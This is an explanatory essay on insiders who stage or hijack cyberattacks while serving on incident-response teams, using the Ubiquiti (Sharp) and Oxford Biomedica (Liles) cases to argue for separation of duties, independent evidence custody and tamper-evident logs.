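# Insider sabotage disguised as external attack, and separation of duties in incident response

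## What incident responders do, and how a staged attack exploits them

Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a security breach. An organisation's own security staff do much of it, together with its engineers, managers, lawyers and any outside firms it hires. All of them are insiders, which in security means anyone with authorised access, including contractors and hired responders. Occasionally, one of them carried out the attack. A developer at Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, stole company data in December 2020, then posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded a ransom for it while working on the team investigating the theft.

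A staged attack is an insider's own act presented as the work of an outside attacker. It is hard to recognize as staged even when the insider has no part in the response, and when the insider does have a part, the victim depends on the culprit to learn what happened. AI developers have particular reason to worry because their responders may handle model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which let anyone who copies them run it) and evaluation logs (records of what testers asked a model, what it did and how it scored).

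The usual American definition of an incident applies regardless of who caused it, so theft by an employee qualifies as much as theft by a foreign gang. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an incident as any occurrence that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or any violation of law or security policy. But all seven of the guide's examples read most naturally as the work of outsiders, which is probably how most responders picture an incident when an alert comes in.

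### From alert to recovery

Extortion is a convenient disguise for an insider because it explains both the theft and the thief's anonymity. Much of it relies on ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can offer to sell the victim the key. Increasingly, the criminals also copy the data and threaten to publish it. Some have skipped the encryption and relied on that threat alone, as The Record reported of the group Scattered Spider.

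The State of Nevada suffered an ordinary ransomware attack in 2025 and later published an account of it. On 14 May an employee unknowingly downloaded a doctored copy of a tool that IT staff often use, and it installed a hidden backdoor, NDTV reported. In mid-August the intruders connected to one machine after another, took account credentials from a password vault and deleted event logs, which record who logged in and what they did. On 24 August they deleted the backups and released the ransomware; the Governor's Technology Office noticed a statewide outage about twenty minutes later, according to a summary by Paubox, a seller of secure email.

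They could do so much damage at once because they had administrator access to the server that managed the state's virtual machines (software that behaves like separate computers). An administrator can change any setting on a system, create or remove other people's accounts and, usually, erase the system's logs.

The Technology Office then brought in the state's chief information officer, Timothy Galluzi, and other officials to take command, according to Barracuda's *Nevada ransomware attack offers lessons in statewide cyber resilience* (2025). In Nelson and colleagues' scheme, senior leaders may reserve the most serious decisions, such as whether to shut down or rebuild a critical service, and each incident may have a designated lead. Incident handlers are responsible for containment, which means stopping the damage from spreading. Nevada's response team isolated the affected virtual machines.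 A written policy should settle beforehand which roles may disconnect, seize or switch off equipment, so that responders don't have to argue about it during an incident.

Nevada also engaged lawyers and the investigation firm Mandiant through its cyber-insurer, a common route in the United States. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes this route, drawing on 69 interviews, mostly with responders, insurers and lawyers. A policyholder calls the insurer's hotline, and the operator, typically a law firm, recommends investigators from the insurer's pre-approved list. A lawyer often hires the investigators on the victim's behalf and directs their work, mainly to keep their findings confidential if somebody sues. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, reported that lawyers directed half of its investigations in 2020, according to Lawfare's *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality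 of Cyber Incident Response*.

Handlers also gather logs and other data, work out the order of events and look for the root cause. Nelson and colleagues regard everything handlers collect as evidence, even when nobody expects a prosecution, but concede that responders may not follow formal chain-of-custody procedures (a written record of who held each item, and when) in every incident. They add that the incident lead, who runs the response, is often also responsible for safeguarding its records.

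Nevada refused to pay, and the governor's announcement, *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025), credited the speed of the recovery to playbooks (step-by-step procedures written in advance) and standing agreements with vendors. A victim that does consider paying will often hire a ransom negotiator to bargain with the extortionists. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) explains that the negotiator opens a channel to the attackers, frequently a portal on their own site, finds out what they want, considers whether backups or existing decryption tools would make payment unnecessary, and haggles over the sum. If the victim agrees to pay, the negotiator can buy the cryptocurrency and send it. The "operator" who wrote the ransomware usually splits the proceeds with the "affiliate" who broke in, and the affiliate tends to get the larger share.

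A single ransom negotiator can handle a great deal of money. Cable and colleagues traced 465 likely ransom addresses, which had received $401 million between August 2019 and December 2022, to a single origin on the Bitcoin ledger that they think one negotiator probably operated. *Guidance for organisations considering payment in ransomware incidents*, written by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with three insurance bodies, says the decision to pay still belongs to the victim. Payment may be unlawful if the recipient is under sanctions. The guidance also warns victims to check independently how the attackers got in and not to accept the attackers' own explanation.

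Responders are supposed to try to identify who carried out an attack, but ordinary incidents often end without this attribution. According to Audacy's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*, the attacker was still unknown when Nevada released its report in November. By then the state had been back in operation for weeks. An organisation can recover without identifying the attacker, which suits an insider who wants the case closed with the attack blamed on an unknown outsider.

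Management and its lawyers decide what the law requires them to tell regulators, customers and the public. Nelson and colleagues recommend that designated people contact the police and regulators, under criteria in the response plan and with management's approval. Nevada worked with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and informed a former employee whose personal details were in one of the files. The recovery took 50 state employees 28 days and cost $259,000 in overtime and about $1.3 million in outside help, which the insurer covered.

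### What a dishonest responder can do

Responders get wide access because they cannot work without it, and they get it quickly because an intruder can do more damage while they wait for permission to read each server's logs. *Cyber Incident Response*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider engaging outside counsel and a forensic investigator within hours of identifying a significant incident. Incident response also involves more people than it used to. When the previous edition of the American guide appeared in 2012, a separate team usually finished the job in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues now write that recovery often takes weeks or months and involves many parties inside and outside the organisation.

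They warn that service providers often have privileged access to a client's systems, so the client should consider the risk of malicious insiders at the provider. They recommend monitoring what providers do on those systems, and suggest non-disclosure agreements and contract clauses to deter leaks. Such terms may discourage a responder from leaking information, but they do little to stop one from lying to the client.

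A dishonest responder can misdirect an investigation without forging evidence. Investigators work from hypotheses, and someone has to decide which logs to pull first and which unusual connections to pursue. A confident colleague who knows the systems well can persuade the others to spend a week tracing a foreign IP address. If the logs expire in that time, the team may be unable to identify the saboteur.

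An insider can destroy evidence just as discreetly, because much of the destruction looks like recovery. Wiping and rebuilding a compromised server is a normal step, and it removes any evidence the server held. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough investigation may conflict with a quick return to normal operations. The insider need only argue for speed, and plenty of managers whose systems are down will agree.

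The third advantage is knowledge of the investigation, which outsiders go to some trouble to get. In 2023 the FBI and CISA warned that members of Scattered Spider searched victims' email and chat for discussion of the intrusion and frequently joined responders' calls about it, sometimes under invented identities backed by fake social media profiles. Industrial Cyber's *FBI, CISA warn of Scattered Spider hackers targeting commercial facilities* quotes the agencies' explanation that the intruders probably wanted to learn how security teams were hunting them so they could find new ways in. An insider on the response team is invited to such calls and can learn whether the team suspects an insider early enough to act on it.

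Sparse written records make all this easier. Woods and colleagues found that lawyers generally discouraged investigators from putting preliminary findings in writing, and that most advised against a final report, for fear that litigants would obtain it. One responder told them that lawyers ask for a formal report in less than 5 per cent of cases, and one of the largest American cyber-insurers saw a forensic report in less than 5 per cent of claims. Woods and colleagues were concerned that organisations fail to learn from breaches, and did not study fraud. But when findings exist mainly in conversation, fewer documents can contradict a false account. The British guidance instead recommends keeping a careful record, on systems the incident has not touched, of decisions, actions and data, including any data that is missing.

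### Four patterns of deceit

Responders and other insiders can abuse an incident in four ways, and each leaves different traces.

In the simplest staged attack, the insider invents the outside attacker. The insider steals or damages something with their own access, hides the connection and writes to the company as a stranger. The insider has fabricated all the evidence that points to an outsider, so investigators who follow the technical evidence far enough should find a colleague. The insider therefore has an obvious reason to want a place on the response team.

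In a hijacked attack, real criminals break in and send a demand, and an insider then exploits it for private profit, for instance by replacing the criminals' payment address with a different one. Investigators can confirm every detail of the break-in and still miss the fraud, because the fraud is in the correspondence and the payment, the only parts that are staged.

A hired responder may also be working with the attackers. The victim has usually told this person in confidence how good its backups are, how long it can survive without its files, and how much it is prepared to pay. Ransomware groups already price their demands by the victim's revenue, as Cable and colleagues note, so a negotiator's inside knowledge is worth money to them. The victim's logs may show nothing wrong, because the responder can collude with the attackers entirely through messages that the victim never sees.

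Finally, a responder who had no part in an attack may still misdescribe it, either as smaller than it was or as something other than a breach. The likely motive is to spare the organisation or the responder the consequences of disclosure. This is not strictly a staged attack, because an outsider really carried it out, but the responder's record of it is false. That record misleads mostly people outside the organisation: customers, regulators and sometimes the police.

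Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame an innocent employee for an outsider's attack. Logs record which account was used, and an outsider with stolen credentials uses an employee's account. Nevada's intruders took credentials from the state's own password vault, and the attack began with a download that an employee made by accident. A hurried investigator could have used those facts to build a plausible case against a member of staff. A guilty employee can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming that someone stole their password. To attribute an attack, investigators therefore need evidence that the suspect could not have produced or altered, such as an internet provider's records or payment records.

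### Separation of duties

The general remedy, separation of duties, is much older than computers. It divides a sensitive process so that no one person can both commit an abuse and conceal it. In bookkeeping, the person who approves a payment does not keep the ledger, because someone who did both could pay themselves and record the payment as a supplier's bill.

In incident response, the evidence is the equivalent of the ledger. An organisation can entrust it to an evidence custodian, a person or body that holds logs and other evidence and takes no other part in the response. It can require two-person authorisation for dangerous steps such as wiping a server or paying a ransom, so that two authorised people must approve a step before it takes effect. It can also keep a tamper-evident log, which is built so that later changes or deletions can be detected.

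Some duties are already divided in this way, for other reasons. One participant described to Woods and colleagues a regular arrangement, prompted by legal risk, in which one firm investigated ransomware incidents, a second negotiated and a third made the payment. A minority of the lawyers they interviewed preferred to bring in a new investigation firm after a breach, partly to avoid a conflict of interest with the firm that had been guarding the network. Others objected that changing firms delays the response at a critical time, because the old firm already knows the systems and has access to them.

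## Ubiquiti, 2020–2021: a developer investigated his own theft

When Ubiquiti found signs of an intruder in its cloud systems in late December 2020, it put the intruder himself, Nickolas Sharp, on the team that would investigate. Sharp was a senior developer who had joined the company in August 2018 and also looked after the security of its cloud infrastructure, according to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*. He was an obvious choice for the team because he knew the systems and already had access to them.

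Sharp pleaded guilty to three offences in 2023, so no jury tested the evidence, and his plea did not cover every episode in the story. Much of the detail comes from his indictment, which the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, summarised in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021), noting that everything in it was still an allegation. Prosecutors called the victim "Company-1", but reporters soon matched the details to Ubiquiti. The fullest sequence of events is in an episode of Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime. Its presenter, Jack Rhysider, gives times and commands that fit the official account, but he also guesses at what Sharp was thinking, partly from anonymous forum posts.

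### Copying the code

Ubiquiti rented servers and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and kept its source code on GitHub, a site that stores software projects and their change history. Sharp was the company's AWS administrator and had access to GitHub credentials.

In July 2020 he bought a 27-month subscription to Surfshark, a virtual private network (VPN), with his personal PayPal account, according to TechTarget's *Former Ubiquiti engineer arrested for inside threat attack*. A VPN passes a customer's traffic through its own servers, so websites receive the VPN's address instead of the customer's. Rhysider treats the purchase as the first step of the plan. It may have been, but it came five months before the theft, and many people who work in computer security pay for a VPN.

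The first suspicious login came on 10 December, at around three in the morning. In Darknet Diaries' reconstruction, Sharp logged into AWS under his own name, opened a key that gave access to many of the company's other credentials, and logged out at 3:16. Two minutes later, someone behind a VPN used the same key, ran a command that only reports which account the user is logged in as, and left. Rhysider says Sharp had applied for another job that same night, and prosecutors later confirmed that he was interviewing elsewhere during the month of the theft.

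Sharp could have reached most of what he took through his own account. The key was useful because it did not carry his name. To anyone reading the logs, the theft would look like the work of an outsider with stolen credentials, as most real intrusions into cloud systems do.

He used the same method on GitHub on the evening of 21 December. He browsed the private code repositories under his own account and logged out. A minute later he came back through the VPN, on a shared account with access to everything, and began to clone the repositories, copying all their code and history. He continued until about five in the morning. He cloned 155 repositories in total, according to the indictment, TechTarget reported.

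Accounts differ on how much he took from AWS. TechSpot's *Former developer of Ubiquiti confessed to stealing data* reported that he stole private files from there on 10 December, but Rhysider describes only the brief identity check that night. Prosecutors referred to "gigabytes" of confidential data without specifying how much came from AWS and how much from GitHub. Most of it seems to have come from GitHub.

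The next day Sharp messaged a colleague to ask whether an employee could collect money from Ubiquiti's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws. The colleague told him that the company paid staff only for reporting exposed credentials. The colleague also thought the question odd and saved the message.

### Changing how long the logs lasted

According to Darknet Diaries, after copying the code, Sharp logged back into AWS and set the log retention period to a single day, after which the system would delete the records of what he had done.

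For an insider, shortening the retention period has several advantages over deleting the logs by hand. Nevada's intruders deleted event logs outright in 2025, and a gap in the logs is a sign that somebody had something to hide. With a shorter retention period, the system deletes the logs itself, every day until somebody notices the setting. The insider leaves behind one altered number, and a colleague who finds it may well assume it was changed to cut the storage bill. Once the rule takes effect, the system also deletes existing logs older than a day, including records of what the insider did before thinking of changing the setting.

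Setting log retention periods is part of an administrator's job, but prosecutors treated the developer's change to them as damage to Ubiquiti's computers. Although copying the code had left the originals intact, the first count against him was intentionally damaging a protected computer. In their summary of the indictment, prosecutors described the damage as altering "log retention policies and other files".

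Shortened logs also make it harder for a company to learn what an intruder saw. Ubiquiti told customers it had no evidence that user data had been compromised, but SecurityWeek noted that the company could not rule this out and had advised them to change their passwords. It is hard to say how much Sharp's one-day rule contributed to that uncertainty. Some records certainly survived, since his sessions could be timed to the minute.

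Sharp also changed the names attached to his sessions. A session is one continuous period of activity by a logged-in user, and a person with enough access can change its name. According to Darknet Diaries, Sharp renamed eighteen sessions so that they appeared to belong to colleagues who ran the company's software systems. Rhysider is unsure whether Sharp meant to frame them or only to hide himself, but the U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), accused him of "attempting to implicate innocent employees in his attack".

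The two readings differ little in practice, because an investigator who trusted the labels would have suspected somebody else at Ubiquiti, whatever Sharp intended. Suspicion of a colleague does not fit well with the outside hacker he was about to invent, although he may have wanted a second explanation in case the first failed. Prosecutors did not claim in their announcements that he later accused a colleague during the investigation.

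### On the response team

Ubiquiti's staff noticed strange activity before the end of December, and the company announced internally that data had left its systems. It formed a response team and assigned Sharp to it.

The public record is weakest on what he did there. Prosecutors said that he was "purportedly working to remediate" the breach, which suggests that he contributed little but is not an accusation that he steered the inquiry. On the podcast Darknet Diaries, Rhysider goes further. He describes long hours of pointless work, and says that when colleagues became interested in the attacker's use of Surfshark, Sharp told them he had never used it. That account is plausible, because Sharp told the FBI much the same in March, but its source is the podcast.

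No one disputes that he sent the ransom demand while he was on the team. A few senior employees received it by email at about 4 a.m. one day in early January 2021. He posed as an anonymous hacker and asked for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. Half was for returning the stolen data and half was for revealing the location of a "backdoor", a hidden way into the company's systems that the hacker claimed to have found. The deadline was midnight on 9 January.

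The backdoor made the outside hacker more believable because it explained how a stranger might have got in, and it gave the responders something to look for. Sharp could also sell his employer the solution to a problem it was already paying him to solve.

One senior employee received a copy of the demand, with samples of the stolen files, on Keybase, an encrypted chat service. Sharp used Keybase himself and had colleagues among his contacts there. Rhysider finds the choice odd for an outsider, who would have had to find out which employees used the service and under what names. It was a small clue at best, since hackers do look up their victims' staff.

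Ubiquiti refused to pay and called in law enforcement. Refusing was easier for Ubiquiti than for many victims because Sharp had encrypted nothing, so business carried on and the only threat was publication. Three minutes before the deadline, The Record reported, the "hacker" wrote to the employee on Keybase: "No BTC. No talk. We done here." The message linked to a public folder containing some of the stolen files. Ubiquiti asked Keybase to take them down, and DomainTools' *The Call Is Coming From Inside the House* says they were removed fairly quickly.

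On 11 January the company emailed its customers about unauthorised access to IT systems "hosted by a third-party cloud provider". Amazon did host the systems, but a customer could easily have concluded from this wording that the provider was at fault. Ubiquiti did not publicly confirm the attempted extortion until the spring, and Sharp later made use of both the wording and the delay.

### How investigators identified him

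Sharp's disguise failed because of an ordinary internet outage at his home. According to the indictment, quoted by the security news site SecureWorld, the attacker's copying commands stopped at about 2:16 a.m. on 22 December, around the same time that Sharp's home internet went down. Service returned at about 2:54. Roughly a minute later, the same GitHub account resumed copying, this time from Sharp's home IP address without a VPN.

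Many VPN programs have a "kill switch" that blocks all traffic whenever the VPN drops, to prevent this. Rhysider says Sharp had turned his on, but can only guess why it did not work.

The IP address alone would have been weak evidence, because Sharp worked from home and had every reason to connect to GitHub from there. But the commands from his house continued a job that the attacker had begun behind the VPN, on the same shared account, and the 38-minute break in the copying matched the break in his internet service. If Sharp was innocent, someone else would have had to lose their connection when he did and then resume the theft through his home internet connection.

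Investigators also traced the attacker's use of the Surfshark VPN to an account bought through Sharp's PayPal, according to The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company*. Sharp had changed records in Ubiquiti's AWS systems, but he could not alter those held by PayPal or his internet provider.

According to Darknet Diaries, after Sharp's address turned up in the investigation, Ubiquiti hired forensic specialists and made him hand over his work laptop, his home router and his cameras. The laptop held nothing incriminating, because he had used another one. A VPN hides where traffic is going and what it contains, but the router can still record which device is sending and receiving data, and how much. Sharp's router had recorded that on the night of the theft, a MacBook he had not handed over moved about as much data as the attacker stole. He wiped the MacBook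 but kept it at home, where the FBI later found it.

Agents searched Sharp's house on 24 March 2021. He denied responsibility for the breach and said he had not used Surfshark before it was discovered. When they showed him the purchase records, he said someone else must have used his PayPal account.

For his story to be true, a stranger would have had to take over his PayPal account months earlier, use his home internet connection on the night of the theft and run the download through a MacBook in his house. Each record had an innocent explanation by itself, but the explanations did not fit together. His false statements added five years to the maximum sentence he faced.

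### Posing as a whistleblower

Sharp was still free after the search, and within days he took on a second false identity. He anonymously contacted Brian Krebs, a journalist who runs the widely read site KrebsOnSecurity, and said he was a Ubiquiti employee who had worked on the response to the breach and wanted to expose a cover-up. Krebs published the story on 30 March, and other outlets repeated it.

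ITPro's *Ubiquiti insider says the company downplayed the severity of a major breach* reported at the time that the supposed whistleblower called the breach "catastrophic" and said the company had played it down to protect its share price. He claimed an unknown attacker had obtained root access, the highest level of control, to all of Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. He also said he had reported his concerns to the company's whistleblower hotline and to European data protection regulators. Prosecutors later confirmed that he had tried to get regulators in the United States and abroad to investigate the company.

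Parts of this account were true, or at least arguable, which must have made it harder to doubt. There had been a breach in which someone misused very powerful access, and the January notice had told customers little. The source had worked on the response, as he said, and could describe it in convincing detail. But the central claim was false, because the unknown attacker was Sharp.

Sharp told Krebs that Ubiquiti did not keep logs, so the company's failure to find evidence of access to customer data proved nothing. The reasoning was sound, because a search can't rule out access during a period for which no records exist. But Sharp had cut the retention period himself, and he was now presenting the missing records as evidence of the company's negligence. A reporter could have confirmed with another employee that logs were missing without learning who was to blame.

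Ubiquiti was also in a poor position to answer. According to TechTarget, the company said that its analysis of the breach had not changed and that the attacker had not targeted customer data. It said it had "well-developed evidence" pointing to someone "with intricate knowledge of our cloud infrastructure", but declined to say more because it was cooperating with a police investigation. By then it suspected Sharp, who was behind the story, but could not say so without interfering in that investigation. Acting openly against him would also have looked like punishing a whistleblower. The Record reported that Ubiquiti fired Sharp shortly afterwards, and prosecutors date the end of his employment to about 1 April.

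### The retraction

Ubiquiti sued Krebs over his coverage. In 2022 Krebs removed the articles from his site and apologised to the company. He acknowledged that the man under indictment had been his only source, and wrote that he no longer trusted the source or the information. The Verge later added his statement to its own story, *Ubiquiti is accused of covering up a ‘catastrophic’ data breach*.

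He retracted the coverage as a whole rather than claim by claim, so the retraction leaves open whether Ubiquiti's January notice was adequate. Rhysider, who has no sympathy for Sharp, still thinks the company misled its customers by making the breach sound like a supplier's problem. A critic of the notice needs only its wording and the dates of later disclosures, not anything Sharp told a reporter.

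Krebs's avoidable mistake was relying on a single source. A real whistleblower in Sharp's position would also have been anonymous and had inside knowledge, so Krebs could not have used either trait to tell an honest source from a dishonest one. Another member of the response team might have been able to tell him that the company already suspected an insider, though that person may well have refused to talk.

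### The share price

Between 30 and 31 March, Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20 per cent, and the company lost more than $4 billion in market value. News reports generally said that the articles caused the fall. Prosecutors wrote in the text of their announcements that the articles "were followed by" the loss, but in the headings of the 2023 announcements they described it as a result of the articles. The U.S. Attorney, Damian Williams, also attributed the loss to the articles in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, his office's announcement of the plea.

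The stories probably caused much of the fall. A large company seldom loses a fifth of its value in two days without news, and the news about the security of its products was alarming. But the prosecutors did not separate the effect of the stories in their announcements from movements in the wider market, or from anything else investors learned on those days.

Even if the stories caused the whole $4 billion fall in Ubiquiti's market value, Sharp's lies may not account for all of it. The stories also gave investors true information that Ubiquiti had not publicised, and the company confirmed the extortion attempt soon afterwards. An accurate article reporting that a trusted administrator had stolen the source code and demanded a ransom might also have lowered the share price, so nobody can say how much of the fall resulted from Sharp's false claim of an outside attacker.

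The loss was also a fall in Ubiquiti's share price, not money that left the company's accounts. Shareholders lost money if they sold at the bottom or if the price stayed down. The loss was more than two thousand times the restitution the court ordered.

### Plea, sentence and the "security drill"

FBI agents arrested Sharp on 1 December 2021. The indictment had four counts: damaging a protected computer, sending an extortionate threat across state lines, wire fraud, and making false statements to the FBI. He was not charged with misleading the press. On 2 February 2023 he pleaded guilty to all but the extortion count, which prosecutors dropped as part of the deal. Dropping it made little difference to his possible sentence, because it carried a maximum of two years and the other three counts carried up to 35.

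Lee (2023) reported in *For Stealing Files From Ubiquiti Nickolas Sharp Got SDNY Plea Deal* that the two sides had agreed on a federal sentencing guidelines range of 97 to 121 months, or roughly eight to ten years. On 10 May 2023, Judge Katherine Polk Failla sentenced Sharp to six years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. She also ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution and to forfeit property he had used in the crimes.

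Sharp had asked for no prison time. He told the court that the theft began as an "unsanctioned security drill" and had left Ubiquiti safer, according to TechSpot's *Former Ubiquiti engineer sentenced to six years for stealing company data*. Failla did not accept this and told him that it was not up to him to play God.

The claim is not absurd on its face, since companies do hire people to attack their systems, and such tests work best when most of the staff do not know about them. Sharp also had a point about Ubiquiti's security. One key gave access to a large share of the company's credentials, a shared account could copy all of its code, and a single administrator could shorten how long logs were kept without anyone stopping him. If Sharp had copied a few repositories and taken the evidence to his managers the next morning, he might have been in trouble, but he would have had a reasonable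 defense.

Sharp's conduct after 22 December largely undermines his claim that the theft was a security drill. By then he had proved that someone with his access could take the code unnoticed, so a tester would have had no reason to continue. Testers also keep careful records so that their client knows what they did and how to fix the weaknesses they found, but Sharp shortened how long logs were kept and put colleagues' names on his sessions. He then demanded money, published company files when he wasn't paid, and lied to federal agents. He admitted acting for financial gain when he pleaded guilty, and called the theft a drill only later, when he was asking for a lighter sentence. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reported that the judge rejected the claim.

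### The powers he held at once

Sharp had access to the credentials that protected Ubiquiti's code, and he could use accounts that were not in his name. He could also set how long certain logs were kept and change the names on recorded sessions. After the company discovered the theft, he joined the investigation. None of these powers was unusual for a senior cloud engineer at a company of about 800 people, but together they allowed him to steal the data, remove some of the evidence and watch his colleagues investigate.

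To keep Sharp off the response team, Ubiquiti would have needed a rule that nobody who administers a breached system may investigate it, because in December nobody had a reason to exclude him in particular. The rule would have denied him inside knowledge of the investigation, and perhaps the chance to waste his colleagues' time. But such a rule also removes the people who understand the system best when the team most needs them, and it produces no new evidence.

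Ubiquiti would probably have exposed Sharp sooner if he had not controlled the logs. *Whodunnit cybercrook gets 6 years for ransoming his own employer*, a commentary by the security company Sophos, recommends logs that nobody can alter and a second person's approval for sensitive actions. If Ubiquiti had sent a copy of its AWS logs to someone outside the cloud team, Sharp would have gained nothing by shortening the retention period on his own copy.

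The most useful entry in that copy would have been from 10 December, when Sharp's own account opened the key two minutes before the "intruder" used it. The investigators may have had to reconstruct this later from whatever records survived. With complete logs, they could have found it in the first days by checking who had last opened the key. That evidence would have been reason enough to take Sharp off the team and ask for his router, possibly before he sent the ransom note, though it would not have proved his guilt.

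## Oxford Biomedica, 2018: an analyst diverted a real ransom demand

On 27 February 2018 an outsider broke into part of the computer systems of Oxford Biomedica, a British gene and cell therapy company, and emailed senior staff to demand £300,000 in bitcoin. Ashley Liles, the company's IT security analyst, then in his early twenties, worked with colleagues and the police to investigate. Unlike Sharp, who had invented a hacker, Liles impersonated the real one, and within days he was trying to get the ransom for himself.

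The analyst pleaded guilty in 2023 to blackmail and to unauthorised access to a computer with intent to commit other offences, so no jury ruled on the evidence. Most of the public detail comes from press reports of the court hearings and two statements by the South East Regional Organised Crime Unit (SEROCU), the police unit that investigated him. SEROCU did not name the company, but the Oxford Mail did, according to IT Brew's *UK security analyst goes rogue, blows it* (2023).

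### How the diversion worked

Liles first accessed board email. Prosecutors said he accessed Peter Nolan's account 320 times between 2 and 9 March, according to Protos' *IT guy jailed for ‘piggybacking’ $390k bitcoin blackmail plot*. Nolan was a director until he retired that July, according to Oxford Biomedica's *Annual report and accounts 2018*. SEROCU first referred to one board member's private emails and later to "senior board members", so Liles may have read other accounts too.

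Even if the mail server logged several accesses per sitting, 320 in eight days is far more than he needed to change one message. He was presumably also reading the directors' correspondence to see whether they were inclined to pay.

He then altered the attacker's original email, replacing the bitcoin payment address with his own. A payment address is a long string of random-looking letters and digits with no name attached, so a director who reread the message would have been unlikely to notice the change. SEROCU's statements don't explain how he edited an email that had already arrived. Some email programs let users edit and save received messages, so it may not have been difficult with access to the mailbox. He could also have replaced the original with a doctored copy.

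Next, he set up an email address almost identical to the attacker's, so any reply to it would go to him. He used it to send the company another message with his own payment details, according to SEROCU's statement on his sentence, which the blogger Dissent (2023) reproduced in *UK*, a post on DataBreaches.Net.

SEROCU's earlier statement, as reported in the local newspaper The Comet, put more weight on the edited demand. The later statement mentions only the near-identical email address and the new message. If Liles both edited the original demand and sent the new message, each made the other more convincing. A cautious director might have checked the payment details in the new message against the first email, and would have found Liles's payment address there too.

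Finally, he kept writing as the attacker to press the company to pay. Computer Weekly's *Bumbling IT security analyst convicted of blackmail offences* notes that real ransomware gangs commonly do this too, so the directors had no reason to find the extra messages odd.

If Oxford Biomedica had paid Liles, it would have got nothing in return. Accounts differ on what the first attacker had done. Computer Weekly says he encrypted the company's systems, while the security writer Graham Cluley, in *Rogue IT security worker who impersonated ransomware gang is sentenced to jail*, says he stole information. SEROCU said only that he had accessed part of the systems. In either case, Liles could not have supplied a decryption key or deleted the attacker's copies of any files, because according to Cluley he had no connection to the first attack.

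If the company had paid Liles, the real attacker would probably have written again to complain of not being paid. By then the company could not have reversed the bitcoin payment, and the directors might well have concluded that the criminals were trying to charge them twice.

### Why a real attack was better cover

Blackmailers often bluff. Switzerland's NCSC, in *Blackmail emails in circulation* (2026), tells people to ignore emails whose senders claim to hold their card details and other personal data. Oxford Biomedica could not dismiss its demand so easily, because its own staff could see that somebody had broken in. The break-in made Liles's threat believable without his having to steal anything, whereas Sharp had to steal a large amount of source code before anyone would take his invented hacker seriously. That theft left the evidence used to convict him.

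The real break-in also protected Liles from the investigation, because tracing it would have correctly led investigators to a stranger. Even evidence of his own snooping could have misled them, since they would naturally suspect the intruder if they noticed strange access to a director's mailbox a week after the break-in.

Liles also had a real ransom demand to copy. He knew the sum, the sender's address and the attacker's writing style, all of which someone inventing an attacker would have to make up and keep consistent. SEROCU said he used what he learned from the investigation to mount his own attack.

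But a real attack had drawbacks for him too. The police and his colleagues were already examining the company's systems, so they were more likely to notice him. The real attacker could also write at any moment and repeat the true payment address. Liles could intercept such a message only if he saw it before the directors did, which may be another reason he opened Nolan's account so often.

He also had little time to prepare. Malwarebytes' *Employee guilty of joining ransomware attack on his own company* (2023) calls the scheme opportunistic rather than premeditated, and the dates support that. According to the prosecution, he was in Nolan's mailbox three days after the demand arrived. Sharp, by contrast, had bought his VPN subscription five months before he stole anything.

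### How the police traced him

The company refused to pay, and someone noticed the unauthorised access to the directors' email. Investigators traced it to an IP address at Liles's home, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IT Security Pro Jailed for Attempted Extortion*. Protos reports that he read the emails "via company computers". Both could be true if he used a work laptop at home, but nobody has confirmed that. The home address is better supported because both police statements mention it.

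As in Sharp's case, the home IP address proved little by itself, since Liles might have had good reason to connect to company systems from home. It is much harder to think of a good reason for him to open a director's mailbox hundreds of times, particularly without telling anyone.

Officers arrested Liles in 2018 and seized a computer, a laptop, a phone and a USB stick from his home, according to ITPro's *Rogue IT worker extorted company after hijacking ransomware attack*. He had wiped the devices days earlier, which Protos says he did when he realised that the police were closing in. As a member of the response team he was well placed to find that out, but the police did not say whether or how he knew.

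The police recovered the data anyway, and SEROCU said it provided "direct evidence of his crimes". SEROCU did not say how the data was recovered. Deleting files or quickly reformatting a disk often leaves the contents in place until new data overwrites them, so a forensic examiner may still be able to read much of a device that seems empty. The recovered data tied the scheme to Liles's own devices, which the IP address alone could not do.

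### Five years to a guilty plea

Liles nevertheless denied any involvement for five years. At least some of the delay was unrelated to the evidence. City AM's *Bitcoin blackmail trial held up* reported that his trial was due to begin in July 2022, but his barrister did not appear, apparently because of strike action. The court planned to start the next day instead. He changed his plea to guilty at Reading Crown Court on 17 May 2023.

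Liles was guilty of blackmail even though somebody else had made the original threat and nobody had paid. In English law, blackmail is making an unwarranted demand with menaces, and the offence is complete once the demand is made. Liles made his own demand when he wrote to the company posing as the attacker.

On 11 July Judge Hassan Khan sentenced Liles to three years and seven months in prison, with release on licence halfway through. His barrister blamed a "lack of maturity" and pointed out that Liles had made no money and had lost a good career, The Comet reported.

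Khan told Liles that he had caused staff significant anxiety and stress. Khan also cited the chief executive's statement that Liles's actions had caused reputational damage and "outside costs of £245,000", more than four-fifths of the ransom the company had refused to pay. The figure comes from the company, and The Comet's report includes no breakdown. The company would have needed some outside help after the first break-in even if Liles had done nothing, and it is unclear how it separated those costs from the ones he caused.

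### Would a preserved copy of the demand have stopped him?

If on 27 February someone outside the IT team had saved a complete copy of the attacker's email where Liles could not reach it, the company would have compared the payment address in that copy with the one it was about to use. The two would not have matched, and Liles would not have got the money.

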